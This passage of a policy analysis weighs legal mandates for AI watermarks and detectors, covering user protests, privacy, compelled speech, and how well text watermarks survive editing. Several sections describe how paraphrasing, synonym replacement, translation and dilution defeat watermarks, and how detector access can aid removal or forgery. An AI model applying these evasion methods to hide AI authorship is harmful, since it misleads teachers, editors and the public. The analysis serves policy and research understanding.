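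Masnick's claim about deepfakes is hard to test because people can count only the fakes they catch. A detector for AI marks also wouldn't expose a politician who disowns genuine footage, because a missing mark doesn't prove that the footage is real. Proving that would take a signed record from the camera.

The best reply to Masnick is that detectors now serve purposes other than stopping deepfakes. Teachers and editors already receive AI-generated text from people who present it as their own, so part of the threat is real. But this is an argument for text detectors, the least reliable kind. The case for image and video detectors still depends largely on the harm that Masnick disputes. Legislators can't settle how much deception there is by drafting the law better, but they could require a review of the evidence after a few years.

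### Stigma for people who rely on AI help

Six days later, Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) that a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish legitimate users, such as non-native English speakers and some disabled people, from bad ones. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* similarly contrasts a ChatGPT essay that a student submits unchanged with a scientific paper by a researcher who isn't a native English speaker.

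A detector can treat people unequally even when it works as designed. Suppose a university lets students use a chatbot to rephrase awkward sentences, and two students each hand in an 800-token essay. The chatbot chose 200 tokens in the first essay and 600 in the second, because the second student was writing in a foreign language. With the green list described earlier, 60% of the chatbot's tokens might be green, compared with 50% of the students' own. The first essay would then typically have 20 extra green tokens and a *z* of 1.4, and the second would have 60 and a *z* of 4.2. At a threshold of 2.8, the detector would flag only the second student, although both followed the rules.

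Professional writers have similar worries. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a communications team could put an AI watermark on a press release just by having Claude clean up or translate a human draft. The team may have no duty to label the release because, as Barnes & Thornburg point out, the EU's list of public-interest topics doesn't automatically include ordinary marketing. But a journalist with access to the detector could still find the watermark and wrongly conclude that Claude wrote the release.

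Edwards answers that people's assumptions about a watermark are a problem of social norms, and that Anthropic has been open about what its mark means. She advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy not to use Claude at all. That is reasonable for a novelist who uses it for convenience, but someone who depends on AI because of a disability may not have that choice.

Better drafting could help somewhat. The AI Act's exemption for standard editing doesn't protect these users, because Anthropic applies its mark at the model level (The Next Web, 2026). *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) describes a more selective system. The provider writes rules in ordinary language, such as "do not watermark low-risk editing". A software agent proposes watermark settings for each rule, and a separate program checks that the settings are allowed before anyone tests them.

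A law could require something like this for exempt uses, but a provider can't easily tell whether the text a user submits for editing is the user's own. Edwards also warns that if the law banned watermarks on everything except wholly AI-generated text, Article 50(2) would lose most of its usefulness. It would be simpler to require every positive result to state that the mark shows AI was involved, not that AI wrote the text. That would correct an honest misunderstanding but wouldn't help with readers who disapprove of any AI use.

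### The protests over Claude's watermark

Thousands of people argued online about Anthropic's August announcement. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, sort the complaints into four claims: that the watermark makes Claude's output worse, that it secretly identifies users, that it is easy to remove and that nobody can escape it. The last two can't both be true, and research on similar watermarks contradicts both. Those watermarks largely survive light edits but not a full rewrite.

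Some writers objected on principle. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) treats any steering of word choice as adulteration. In Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out*, an author who wrote all of his new book himself, but used Claude for editing and research, says he is "furious".

Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions, according to a Business Insider report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). One of them, public policy worker Arturo Villarroya, gave up a plan that starts at $100 a month. He feared that a watermark left by translation or a spelling check could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict AI rules. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* mentions other users who admitted that they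 didn't want clients or teachers to detect AI-generated work.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. That statement covers only the first few days, but it suggests that far fewer people left than one might have expected from OpenAI's 2023 survey of ChatGPT users. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI asked about a competitor without a watermark, but Anthropic's largest competitors had also signed the Code.

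Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaint that watermarking lowers quality on two open-weight models, Gemma and Llama, using Google's public version of SynthID-Text. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark, then a second unmarked set to measure how much answers vary between runs. An AI judge preferred the watermarked answers 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, so the watermark made no more difference than running the model again.

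On 364 programming problems, watermarking slightly lowered Llama's pass rate but not Gemma's. Llama's watermarked programs passed their tests 60.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for its unmarked ones, a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain. Gemma's figures were 61.8% and 61.4%. Outsiders can't test whether Claude's code is similarly affected, because they can't switch off its watermark.

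Nemecek and colleagues argue that the real failure is this lack of verification, and that people who can't check a company's assurances will assume the worst. A law could fix much of this by requiring providers to release matched samples with and without the watermark and to disclose their settings. Tests on these samples should cover safeguards as well as quality, because *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) reports a finding that watermarking can alter a model's adherence to its safeguards.

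The demand for an opt-out is much harder to satisfy. People who want to hide their use of AI would be the first to switch the watermark off, so a general opt-out would defeat the watermark's purpose. Users outside the EU who object to having a European law applied to them have a better case, and OpenAI has shown that a provider can limit its text watermark to EU users.

### Risks to anonymous sources

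Masnick's second essay draws on WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report of seven fictional scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that asks for her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

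In another scenario, a human-rights organisation removes its name from footage of war crimes but keeps it on its work in safer countries. Both sets of files show they were made with the same software. Few people in the region use that software, so a hostile government can work out who shot the footage.

Neither the filmmaker nor the human-rights worker has used AI, and a duty on AI providers wouldn't require either of them to sign anything. Masnick worries that such laws turn C2PA from a voluntary standard into public infrastructure, to which a government could later add a requirement that journalists identify themselves. He concedes that watermarks aren't inherently bad, and WITNESS says provenance systems can strengthen trust in digital content if they have proper safeguards.

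*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes technical safeguards ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity. For example, a photographer could show that a picture came from someone at a particular news agency without being identifiable, even to the agency. A law could require software to leave names out unless the user adds them, and California already bars detectors from revealing personal information without consent. It is harder to prevent someone from matching device names, times and places across many files. In 2028, California will begin requiring new cameras to record their model and the time by default, which will add to the data available for matching.

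Checking a file can also compromise the user's privacy. An online detector can record the user's internet address, approximate location, the time and the item checked. The EU's Code requires signatories to delete the submitted file, and a law could extend that rule to the record of who submitted it. Anthropic asks people to fill in a request form before using its text detector, so a reporter with a leaked document would first have to identify themselves to the company.

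Nemecek and colleagues explain why outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's assurance that its text watermark doesn't identify users. A provider could assign each customer a different key and later identify the customer by checking which key matches a text, without adding anything to the text. No outside experiment could distinguish this from using a single key for everyone. A law could prohibit customer-specific keys, but users would still need an independent auditor to check whether the provider had complied.

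### False reassurance

*Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that mandatory marks on AI-generated content could make deception easier. If people get used to seeing the marks, they may assume that anything without one is real. They would then be more likely to believe a forgery made with a tool that doesn't mark its output.

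Whether labelling some fakes leads viewers to be fooled more often depends on how good they already are at spotting fakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 videos on a platform are AI-made fakes, and marks let the platform label 150 of them. Only 50 of the 850 unlabelled videos are then fake, or about 6% instead of 20%, so people have good reason to trust unlabelled videos more. Even if viewers now believe every unlabelled video, they are fooled 50 times. If they spotted half of all fakes before the labels, they were fooled 100 times, so they are now better off.

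The labels do harm if viewers could spot more than 150 of the 200 fakes without them but stop looking once labels are introduced. FIRE's objection is therefore stronger if Masnick is right that people call out most AI-altered content on their own. It is also stronger if the 50 unmarked fakes are the most damaging, which is plausible because their makers made an effort to avoid a mark.

Edwards worries about institutions as well as viewers. She expects lawyers to interpret a missing watermark in whatever way suits their client, and fears that platforms could eventually remove content because it has a watermark or lacks one. She cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 that found no major platform filtering content this way.

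A law can require detectors to display a notice that a negative result proves nothing. The notice helps people who use a detector, but someone scrolling past an unlabelled video never sees it. No wording can fully solve this problem, because some AI-generated content will always be unmarked.

### Small companies and immature technology

Cost was an early objection. The Center for Data Innovation's *California's AI Transparency Law Is a Misstep Other States Should Avoid* (November 2024) argued that start-ups had less than 16 months to build detection tools, and that building them would take money away from improving their products. California later postponed the Act by seven months.

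The Act now covers small companies. As late as August 2026, Morgan Lewis described it as a law for providers with "a significant user base", but SB 1000 has since removed that threshold. Supporters of a duty can therefore no longer answer objections about small companies by saying the Act doesn't apply to them, though a start-up can still save money by relying on someone else's tool.

Lawmakers could remove most of the remaining burden by restoring the threshold or by adopting the 2023 proposal's rule that only the developer of the underlying model needs a detector. But restoring the threshold would exempt small voice-cloning services, which can hurt the people whose voices they copy as badly as large services can.

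Opponents also warn against writing an immature technique into law. Nemecek and colleagues' results give this warning some support. At a 1% false positive rate, their detector caught only 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. On code it did little better than chance. Meta's researchers had found a much higher detection rate for SynthID-Text with a different model and settings. No agreed test shows which result is closer to what users of Claude or Gemini get, so a legislature would have little basis for setting a minimum detection rate.

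The AI Act largely avoids the objection that a legal duty would lock in one technique, because it names none. The Code is more specific, but Verfassungsblog (2026) points out that the Code also calls on providers to keep testing and overhauling their tools, and finds this approach "generally convincing". Flexible wording therefore answers the objection, but it makes it harder to penalise a company for a weak detector.

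### Compelled speech

In the United States, opponents can also argue that the duty is unconstitutional, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. FIRE applies this limit to any compelled statement, "or even just metadata", and testified against Washington's bill when it still required a detector.

A court would first have to decide how strictly to review such a law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards, two of them named after Supreme Court cases:

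| Standard | Where it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | Directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures | Reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

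Courts have become less willing to apply the standard that is easiest for the government to meet. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, used strict scrutiny to block a law that required social media companies to report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation.

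Supporters of AI marks usually argue that a hidden mark forces no one to say anything. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* describes a court decision on a visible one. California had allowed AI-generated election satire only if it carried a visible disclaimer, and the court struck down the requirement because such a disclaimer "would kill the joke". On a phone, the disclaimer could have filled the whole screen. A hidden mark leaves the joke intact, since viewers learn of it only if they check.

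The compelled-speech objection is stronger for an AI company than for a person who uses its system to make a joke. A C2PA record is a signed statement in the company's name, and a detector has to tell the public whether the company's system made an item. A court could reasonably treat both as compelled speech, but the company would have a hard time winning such a case because the required statements are plain facts about its own product.

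The closest test so far concerns a different California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied *Central Hudson*, the intermediate standard of review. He also said xAI might eventually win.

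Under that standard, California would have to show that its detector requirement directly advances a substantial interest, so evidence that detectors miss most deceptive content could become a constitutional problem. FIRE also objects that such laws cover nearly all AI-generated media and aren't aimed at any specific harm. Drafting can reduce these risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgements and to connect each disclosure to the product. A detector fits this advice if it reports only whether it found the provider's own mark, but not if it has to judge whether a video is misleading.

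The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (Transformer) warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger nearly any disclosure law. Free-speech advocates are divided, since the Knight Institute filed a brief arguing that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

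The same court's November ruling on climate reporting is somewhat encouraging for supporters of detectors. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, California can make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but not, for now, indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. A detector's result is more like the first kind of report, because it concerns what the company's own system produced.

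## The case for a narrower duty

Many objections to a detector duty apply mainly to text, where the signal is weakest and people most often use AI for innocent help. Some people would therefore exempt text from the duty. Others would have developers mark text but limit who can test for the mark. A different approach is to focus on proving that real recordings are real.

### Detectors for images, audio and video only

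California's law already covers only audio and visual content. The voluntary watermarking commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 apparently had the same limit, according to Srinivasan.

Anda Bologa gives good reasons for such a law, though without proposing one, in an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. A fake recording of a politician, a cloned voice authorising a transfer or a fabricated photograph misleads people because they believe the event happened. A written claim that a senator took a bribe is only as credible as the person making it, but a video of the senator taking the money looks like evidence even when an anonymous account posts it.

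Readers often learn much less from knowing that AI helped with a text, because the writer may have done all the research and thinking and used AI only to improve the English. Such writers have a lot to gain from AI. Bologa cites a Carnegie Mellon study of graduate students in which AI cut average writing time by 65% and improved quality, with larger gains for students who used English as a second language.

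Images, audio and video also have more room for a watermark, and they usually reach their audience nearly unchanged. Edwards points out that cutting a mark out of an image or video tends to leave traces, whereas people constantly edit, merge and reformat text, mostly for legitimate reasons. A newsroom usually receives an AI-generated picture of a flood intact, or perhaps cropped, while three colleagues may have already revised a paragraph from a chatbot. Providers have also converged on the C2PA standard for images, audio and video, according to InfoQ, so one program can read several companies' signed records.

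Teachers and literary editors would get nothing from a duty limited to these media. Bologa mentions a University of Reading study in which 94% of fully AI-written answers submitted to real exams went undetected. Without a watermark detector, a university has to rely on classifiers, its staff's judgement or supervised exams. A watermark wouldn't show how much of the work was the student's own, as Bologa points out, but a positive result could still give a teacher a reason to ask for drafts.

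Leaving out text also treats the same deception differently depending on its format. In California, an AI-generated picture of a fake bank letter must carry a hidden mark. The same letter sent as an email needs none, though it may fool just as many people.

Opponents of any duty can answer that detectors don't work well enough even for images. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS examined thirteen companies and found that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six companies' tools recognised all the test images made by its own company's generator. This standard was strict, since a tool failed if it missed a single image, and the duties had only just taken effect. But if these are the results for the media that hold marks best, a legislature can't assume that leaving out text will make the remaining duty effective.

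Detectors also can't always catch the most serious deceptions. Srinivasan expected watermarks to be of limited use against misinformation during elections and disasters, when people have to decide quickly what to believe and deceivers can use unmarked models. An employee who hears a cloned voice on the phone asking for a money transfer has no file to upload before deciding whether to make it. A company that records its calls could check the recording later, which might help an investigation but wouldn't stop the payment.

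### Marks on everything, with text detectors for approved users

OpenAI's practice in the EU is close to this position. Anyone can use its tool to check images and audio, but researchers and expert organisations must apply for access to the text detector. Rijo reports that OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The company treats text differently from other media because people can easily rewrite, translate or edit it. OpenAI adds that views about the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarking "are still developing", so it wants to introduce the technology in phases.

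Vetting users can change what happens after a false positive, though it doesn't make a detector more accurate. A provider or regulator can require an approved university to investigate before accusing anyone, whereas a stranger can post the result online beside the writer's name. 樊 recommends that schools and newsrooms treat a detected mark only as a reason to start a human review, and that they take particular care with short texts and mathematics.

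Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's technical report, also warned 樊 that unrestricted access would let people keep revising a text until the detector stopped finding the mark. Li thinks any wider access would need limits on who can use the tool and how often, and guidance on reading the results.

Supporters of a general duty object that a mark doesn't inform people if they can't read it. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. If the image came from ChatGPT, the friend could check it with OpenAI's public tool. Someone who receives a ChatGPT essay can't check it this way, so the objection applies more strongly to text than to Ball's example.

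Only people a company has approved can check for its mark. That may be enough to investigate a propaganda campaign, since a few research groups can publish their findings for everyone. It is much less useful to a small magazine with one doubtful submission, especially if the editor doesn't know which company's model to suspect. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with a different key. A reader would have to consult a hundred systems. If every company also vetted the people who use its detector, the reader would first need a hundred approvals.

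Srinivasan suggests a trusted organisation modelled on ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. It would keep a public register of detectors or run them itself, so an editor might need only one approval. But if it ran the detectors, companies would have to trust it with their keys, and one security failure could expose many watermarks at once.

A public detector may also be less dangerous than companies assume. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much one would help someone trying to defeat a text watermark. Thorough rewording often defeated the watermark without any detector. Access to a detector that answered only yes or no raised the success rate by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the watermark. A detector that gave detailed scores was much more dangerous because it made it practical to forge the watermark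 in text the model hadn't written. The team, mostly from Meta, calls the overall risk of public detection "real but bounded".

One proposal is to split the watermark between two keys and publish a detector for only one of them. Half the tokens carry a signal for each key, so the public test needs about twice as much text as the provider's full test to reach the same confidence. A forger who used the public detector could make text that passes the public test almost every time, but the provider, which holds both keys, would catch most of these forgeries because the public signal would be suspiciously stronger than the private one. Anyone could use the public test as a first check, but a university would need the provider's full test before disciplining a student, since someone could have forged the watermark to frame them.

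Even if the detector stays private, the public could check that a result is genuine. *DHMark* (2026) describes a system called PVMark that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A provider could use one to prove that it ran its detector honestly on a student's essay without revealing the detector's secret key. The student could then rule out a made-up result, though the detector could still be wrong.

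People who oppose text marks altogether object instead that vetted access gives detectors to institutions that can do more harm with them than hostile readers can, even if it reduces Masnick's worry that such readers will accuse anyone they like. If OpenAI approves a university, the university can find out whether an essay carries a detectable mark, but a student who asked ChatGPT to polish a few sentences of that essay can't.

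A law could let anyone accused because of a detector's result demand a second test and an explanation of the result. Letting students test essays before handing them in would be fairer to those who had used AI within the rules, but it would help cheats just as much. No access rule can separate the two groups, because both would be checking their own essays with the same tool.

### Proving that real recordings are real

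A law can also focus on authentic content. A camera signs a photograph when someone takes it, and editing software adds a signed record of each change. A newspaper can then confirm that a picture came from a particular kind of camera and that someone later brightened it.

The C2PA coalition, which maintains the format, includes news organisations, device makers, online platforms and AI companies, according to OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). Srinivasan reports that the US Congress included provisions in the defence act for the 2024 fiscal year for the Department of Defense to study and pilot such records in the official audio and video it releases. Policymakers usually treat this approach as an addition to AI marks, and California, for example, will require both.

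A major advantage of having cameras sign their footage is that it doesn't require the cooperation of people who make fakes. A propagandist can avoid an AI watermark by using a model that doesn't add one, but the fake still won't have a camera maker's valid signature. Signed footage would also help refute politicians who disown genuine videos, though this benefit is modest if Techdirt's Masnick is right that such denials usually fail anyway.

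A missing signature is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more honest people sign theirs. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 photographs after an earthquake, of which 900 are real and 100 are AI-generated. If 10% of the real ones have a valid signature, the newsroom can quickly confirm that those 90 came from a camera. It still has 910 unsigned pictures, and the chance that each is fake has risen only from 10% to 11%.

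If 80% of the real photographs are signed, only 280 photographs in total are unsigned, and 36% of those are fake. A missing signature is now a useful warning, but it also leads people to suspect 180 genuine photographs. Their owners may have older phones, or may have removed the metadata because they feared a government would identify them. Wider adoption therefore makes authentication more informative but also harder on people who can't or won't use it.

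A valid signature also does not show whether a scene was staged or a caption is false. Like other metadata, it is easily lost when people share the picture. Supporters of a detector duty would add that AI companies can mark their own output at little cost, so it makes little sense to excuse them and place the burden on photographers.

Authentication can do much less for text. A news agency can sign an article, or a ministry a press release, so that readers can tell the original file from an altered copy or an imitation of the issuer's site. But the signature shows who issued the text, not who or what wrote it, and it is lost when the text is copied and pasted.

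No device can record a thought the way a camera records light. Writing software could sign a history of every draft, which would have given Kundizeza's investigators better evidence than ordinary document timestamps. But the history would show only that someone had entered the words over a certain period, not whether they had copied them from a chatbot on another screen. For stronger proof, a school would have to watch students as they wrote, which is a heavy burden for checking routine homework.

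Some writers may prefer to say how they used AI. Masnick points to the REAL Rating, a scale from one to five for the degree of AI use. Readers can learn more from an honest rating than from a watermark, but an editor who doubts a writer's honesty has no way to check the rating.

### What each approach depends on

Each of these positions rests on factual assumptions, and the case for it weakens if they turn out to be wrong.

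| Position | Robustness | False accusations | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors for images, audio and video only | Marks in these media survive ordinary sharing, while marks in text too often fail | Text detectors would harm more honest writers than they would help teachers and editors | Ordinary people can find and use the right media detector before a fake does its damage |
| Text detectors for approved users | Text marks survive often enough to be worth checking, and public access would seriously weaken them | Approved users investigate before they accuse, and accused writers can contest a result | Approval reaches small schools and newsrooms as well as large research groups |
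| Authentication of real recordings | Signatures survive editing software and online platforms | Editors and courts don't treat unsigned recordings as fake | Signing is common, affordable and safe for people who need anonymity |

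## Whether text watermarks survive editing and paraphrase

People often change a chatbot's text before anyone else sees it. When OpenAI released textGrain in October 2026, it tested the watermark against synonym swaps. Its detector caught 92% of unedited 400-token passages. With 10% of the words replaced, it caught 66%, and with 25% replaced, 17%, as 樊 reports. Ten per cent of a passage that long is about 30 words, which a careful editor could easily change without meaning to hide anything.

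The watermark signal is weaker in mathematical text, so a smaller loss can make it undetectable. Rijo writes that the pattern "mostly disappears" when someone rewords or translates the text. He also quotes OpenAI's warning that strong performance under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

### Why a few changed words matter so much

A detector's score normally grows with the square root of the number of tokens, *T*. If editing leaves a share *s* of the signal, the score is proportional to *s*√*T*. When only a quarter of the signal survives, √*T* has to be four times as large to reach the same score, which takes sixteen times as much text. Instead of 400 tokens, the passage would have to be 6,400 tokens long, or nearly 5,000 words.

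Editing also weakens the signal by more than the share of words changed. The keyed number for each token depends on the tokens just before it, so changing one token also spoils the evidence from the next few. If each number depends on the previous *m* tokens, a token still counts only when it and those *m* tokens are unchanged. When an editor changes each token independently with probability *r*, the share of tokens that still count is therefore about (1 − *r*)^(*m*+1). *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) uses this relationship to design its editing tests.

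| Preceding tokens used (*m*) | Signal left after changing 10% of tokens | Signal left after changing 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | 81% | 56% |
| 2 | 73% | 42% |
| 4 | 59% | 24% |

OpenAI's results fit this pattern well. If the scores follow a bell curve, catching 92% of passages at a 1% false positive rate implies an average score of about 3.7 standard deviations. Detection rates of 66% and 17% imply averages of about 2.7 and 1.4, so roughly 73% and 37% of the signal survived the two rounds of replacement. This is only an estimate, partly because words and tokens differ, but it suggests that catching 92% of the more heavily edited passages would require about 2,900 tokens per passage.

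A watermarking scheme that uses fewer preceding tokens to mark each new one withstands editing better. But Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that outsiders can more easily work out such a scheme's pattern from the model's output.

A watermark is also more likely to survive editing if its original signal is strong. In *Prevalence Bounds*, detection rates were still 88–98% after random edits that left about 28–35% of the signal. Those texts presumably started with a much stronger signal than OpenAI's. A score of 12 that falls by two-thirds is still 4, whereas a score of 3.7 falls to 1.2. OpenAI could strengthen its watermark, but that would make ChatGPT's answers less varied.

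### Paraphrase by machines and people

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues trained Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model, and showed that its rewrites evaded several classifiers. According to *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026), Sadasivan and colleagues then applied paraphrasing repeatedly.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether their green-list watermark survived paraphrasing by Dipper and GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. They reported the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen marked text higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On unedited text, the AUC was above 0.999. After paraphrasing, it stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that were 600 tokens long before paraphrasing.

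A university that can tolerate very few false accusations would need a strict threshold, and a detector with those figures could then miss most marked texts, even though it usually scores a marked text higher than an unmarked one. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 20% at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to about 30%.

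The same team also asked volunteers to rewrite marked text to remove the watermark. The rewriting weakened the watermark considerably, but the detector could still find it from about 800 tokens of text on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. People tend to reuse long words and phrases when they paraphrase, which preserves part of the signal.

The team's formula shows how little signal this takes. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary and appear in the text a fraction ε more often than chance would predict, a detector that needs a score of *z* should succeed after about

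*T* = *z*²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens. The experiments used γ = 0.25, and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a *z* of about 4.3. At 800 tokens, ε comes to about 0.26, so the rewritten text would have to contain about 31.5% green tokens instead of 25%.

The 800-token average is about 600 words, and some rewritten texts need more, so this result is more encouraging for long reports than for short essays. The experiments also used a design that favoured detection, with a strong bonus for green tokens and a default scheme that depended on only the one preceding token. OpenAI and Anthropic chose distortion-free schemes, which often give a weaker signal.

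More recent paraphrase tests have gone worse for watermarks. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) studies models that can generate words out of left-to-right order. Its own watermark kept an AUC above 96% after random changes to 20% of the tokens. But after a newer open-weight model paraphrased the answers, detectors set to flag 1% of unmarked text caught only 2.2–8.5% of them, depending on the watermark, so very little useful evidence remained.

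*Linguistic Holonomy* also cites a large study that passed texts through up to five successive rewrites. The detection rate fell from 87.9% on the original outputs to 4.86% after the last rewrite.

Some unusual watermarks survive paraphrase better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model trained to add a watermark when its prompt contains an instruction to do so. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the AUC for three versions of this watermark fell from at least 0.99 to between 0.80 and 0.87. By the same rough conversion as before, however, that is a detection rate of only about 12–24% at a 1% false positive rate.

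### Translation

A model that watermarks its output also marks the translations it produces, but translation can destroy an existing watermark. If someone translates a watermarked English text with a tool that adds no watermark, that tool chooses all the new words, so almost nothing of an ordinary token-based watermark survives.

Researchers have designed watermarks to survive translation, often by grouping words that have the same meaning in different languages. But Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found that developers had tested these methods only in languages with plenty of training data, and that the methods failed when text was translated into other languages. The grouping works on whole words, but in some languages the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, breaks most words into fragments.

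Mohamed and Gubri's alternative changes only the detector. It searches among 133 candidate languages for the translation of the suspicious text that best recovers the watermark signal. This could help a newspaper that receives, for example, propaganda that a chatbot generated in English and someone translated into Estonian. But trying many languages makes a high score by chance more likely, so the detector needs a stricter threshold than it would for a single test.

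### A marked passage in a long document

A watermark can also become hard to detect even if nobody edits the marked text. If someone pastes 400 marked tokens into a human-written document, the signal stays the same, but the chance variation grows with the square root of the whole document's length. In a 4,000-token document, which is ten times as long as the passage, the detection score is about a third of the score for the passage alone.

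*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's watermarking team, tested whether watermarks can be detected in mostly unmarked documents by placing watermarked 400-token answers in Wikipedia text. At a 1% false positive rate, tests of the whole document no longer detected the watermark once the document passed about 4,000 tokens. A detector that also searched shorter stretches still found it with high confidence at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the text was watermarked.

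In an 8,000-token document, Meta's detector could find 400 watermarked tokens when they were in up to three pieces, but its performance fell when they were in five pieces of about 80 tokens each. A supervisor could therefore expect this kind of detector to find a page that a student had pasted into a dissertation, but probably not scattered sentences.

The same idea may help with paraphrased text, because people and software usually rewrite some parts more thoroughly than others. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) argues that a single score for the whole text discards information about this variation, and proposes a detector that tracks the evidence for a watermark in a window that moves through the text.

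### Better detectors and tougher marks

A provider can improve detection without changing how its model generates text. Meta's detector gives more weight to tokens that had plausible alternatives, which it estimates with a second model. In Meta's tests, unweighted scoring gave a typical watermarked text a score that unmarked text would reach about once in 63,000 cases. Weighting with a small model lowered this to about once in 1.6 million, and weighting with the full-size model lowered it to about once in 160 million. Such improvements can also help detect watermarked text published years earlier.

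Edits that insert or remove tokens can also leave the detector misaligned with the text. Chen and colleagues' scheme marks tokens in pairs, and its detector handles this problem by trying several plausible ways of lining the pairs up. They used GPT5-Mini to edit 30% of each passage, either by rephrasing it or by translating it into another language and back. At a 0.1% false positive rate, their method caught 13.3 percentage points more of the rephrased passages than SynthID-Text alone, and 12.3 points more of the translated ones.

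Another approach is to mark the meaning of whole sentences instead of individual tokens, so that the mark can survive rewording. According to *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026), earlier schemes of this kind resist paraphrasing one sentence at a time, but their developers named paraphrase of a whole text as the limit. Meta's team left these schemes out of its comparison because they need an extra model to interpret the sentences, which makes them harder to run in a commercial chatbot. Xiang Li, who worked on textGrain, told 樊 that he sees two ways forward, marks based on meaning and detectors that combine a watermark with other statistical signs of AI writing. He said both still face considerable technical problems.

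Making a watermark harder to remove can also lead to false attribution. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission published in May, compares five approaches: watermarks, marks in a text's structure, metadata, logging and classifiers. Puccetti finds that each legal requirement can nearly be met on its own, but that no approach meets all of them. A mark that survives heavy editing also survives changes to what the text says, so it can make a provider appear responsible for a statement its model never wrote. Signed metadata prevents such forgery but is easily lost.

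The study recommends both watermarks and metadata for general-purpose chatbots, and perhaps logging and classifiers. It suggests metadata for sensitive texts such as medical documents, where a false attribution could be especially harmful. It acknowledges that combining methods still leaves some weaknesses, because a text can lose its signed record while keeping its watermark.

Puccetti concludes that current techniques are "effective, robust and reliable" apart from a few weaknesses. The claim of robustness is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later result of 17%. Under the European Commission's guidelines, marks should withstand ordinary alterations, and replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms is fairly ordinary. OpenAI can still argue that the AI Act requires only what is technically feasible, but a regulator could reasonably ask whether a stronger mark or a better detector was feasible.

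### What theory rules out

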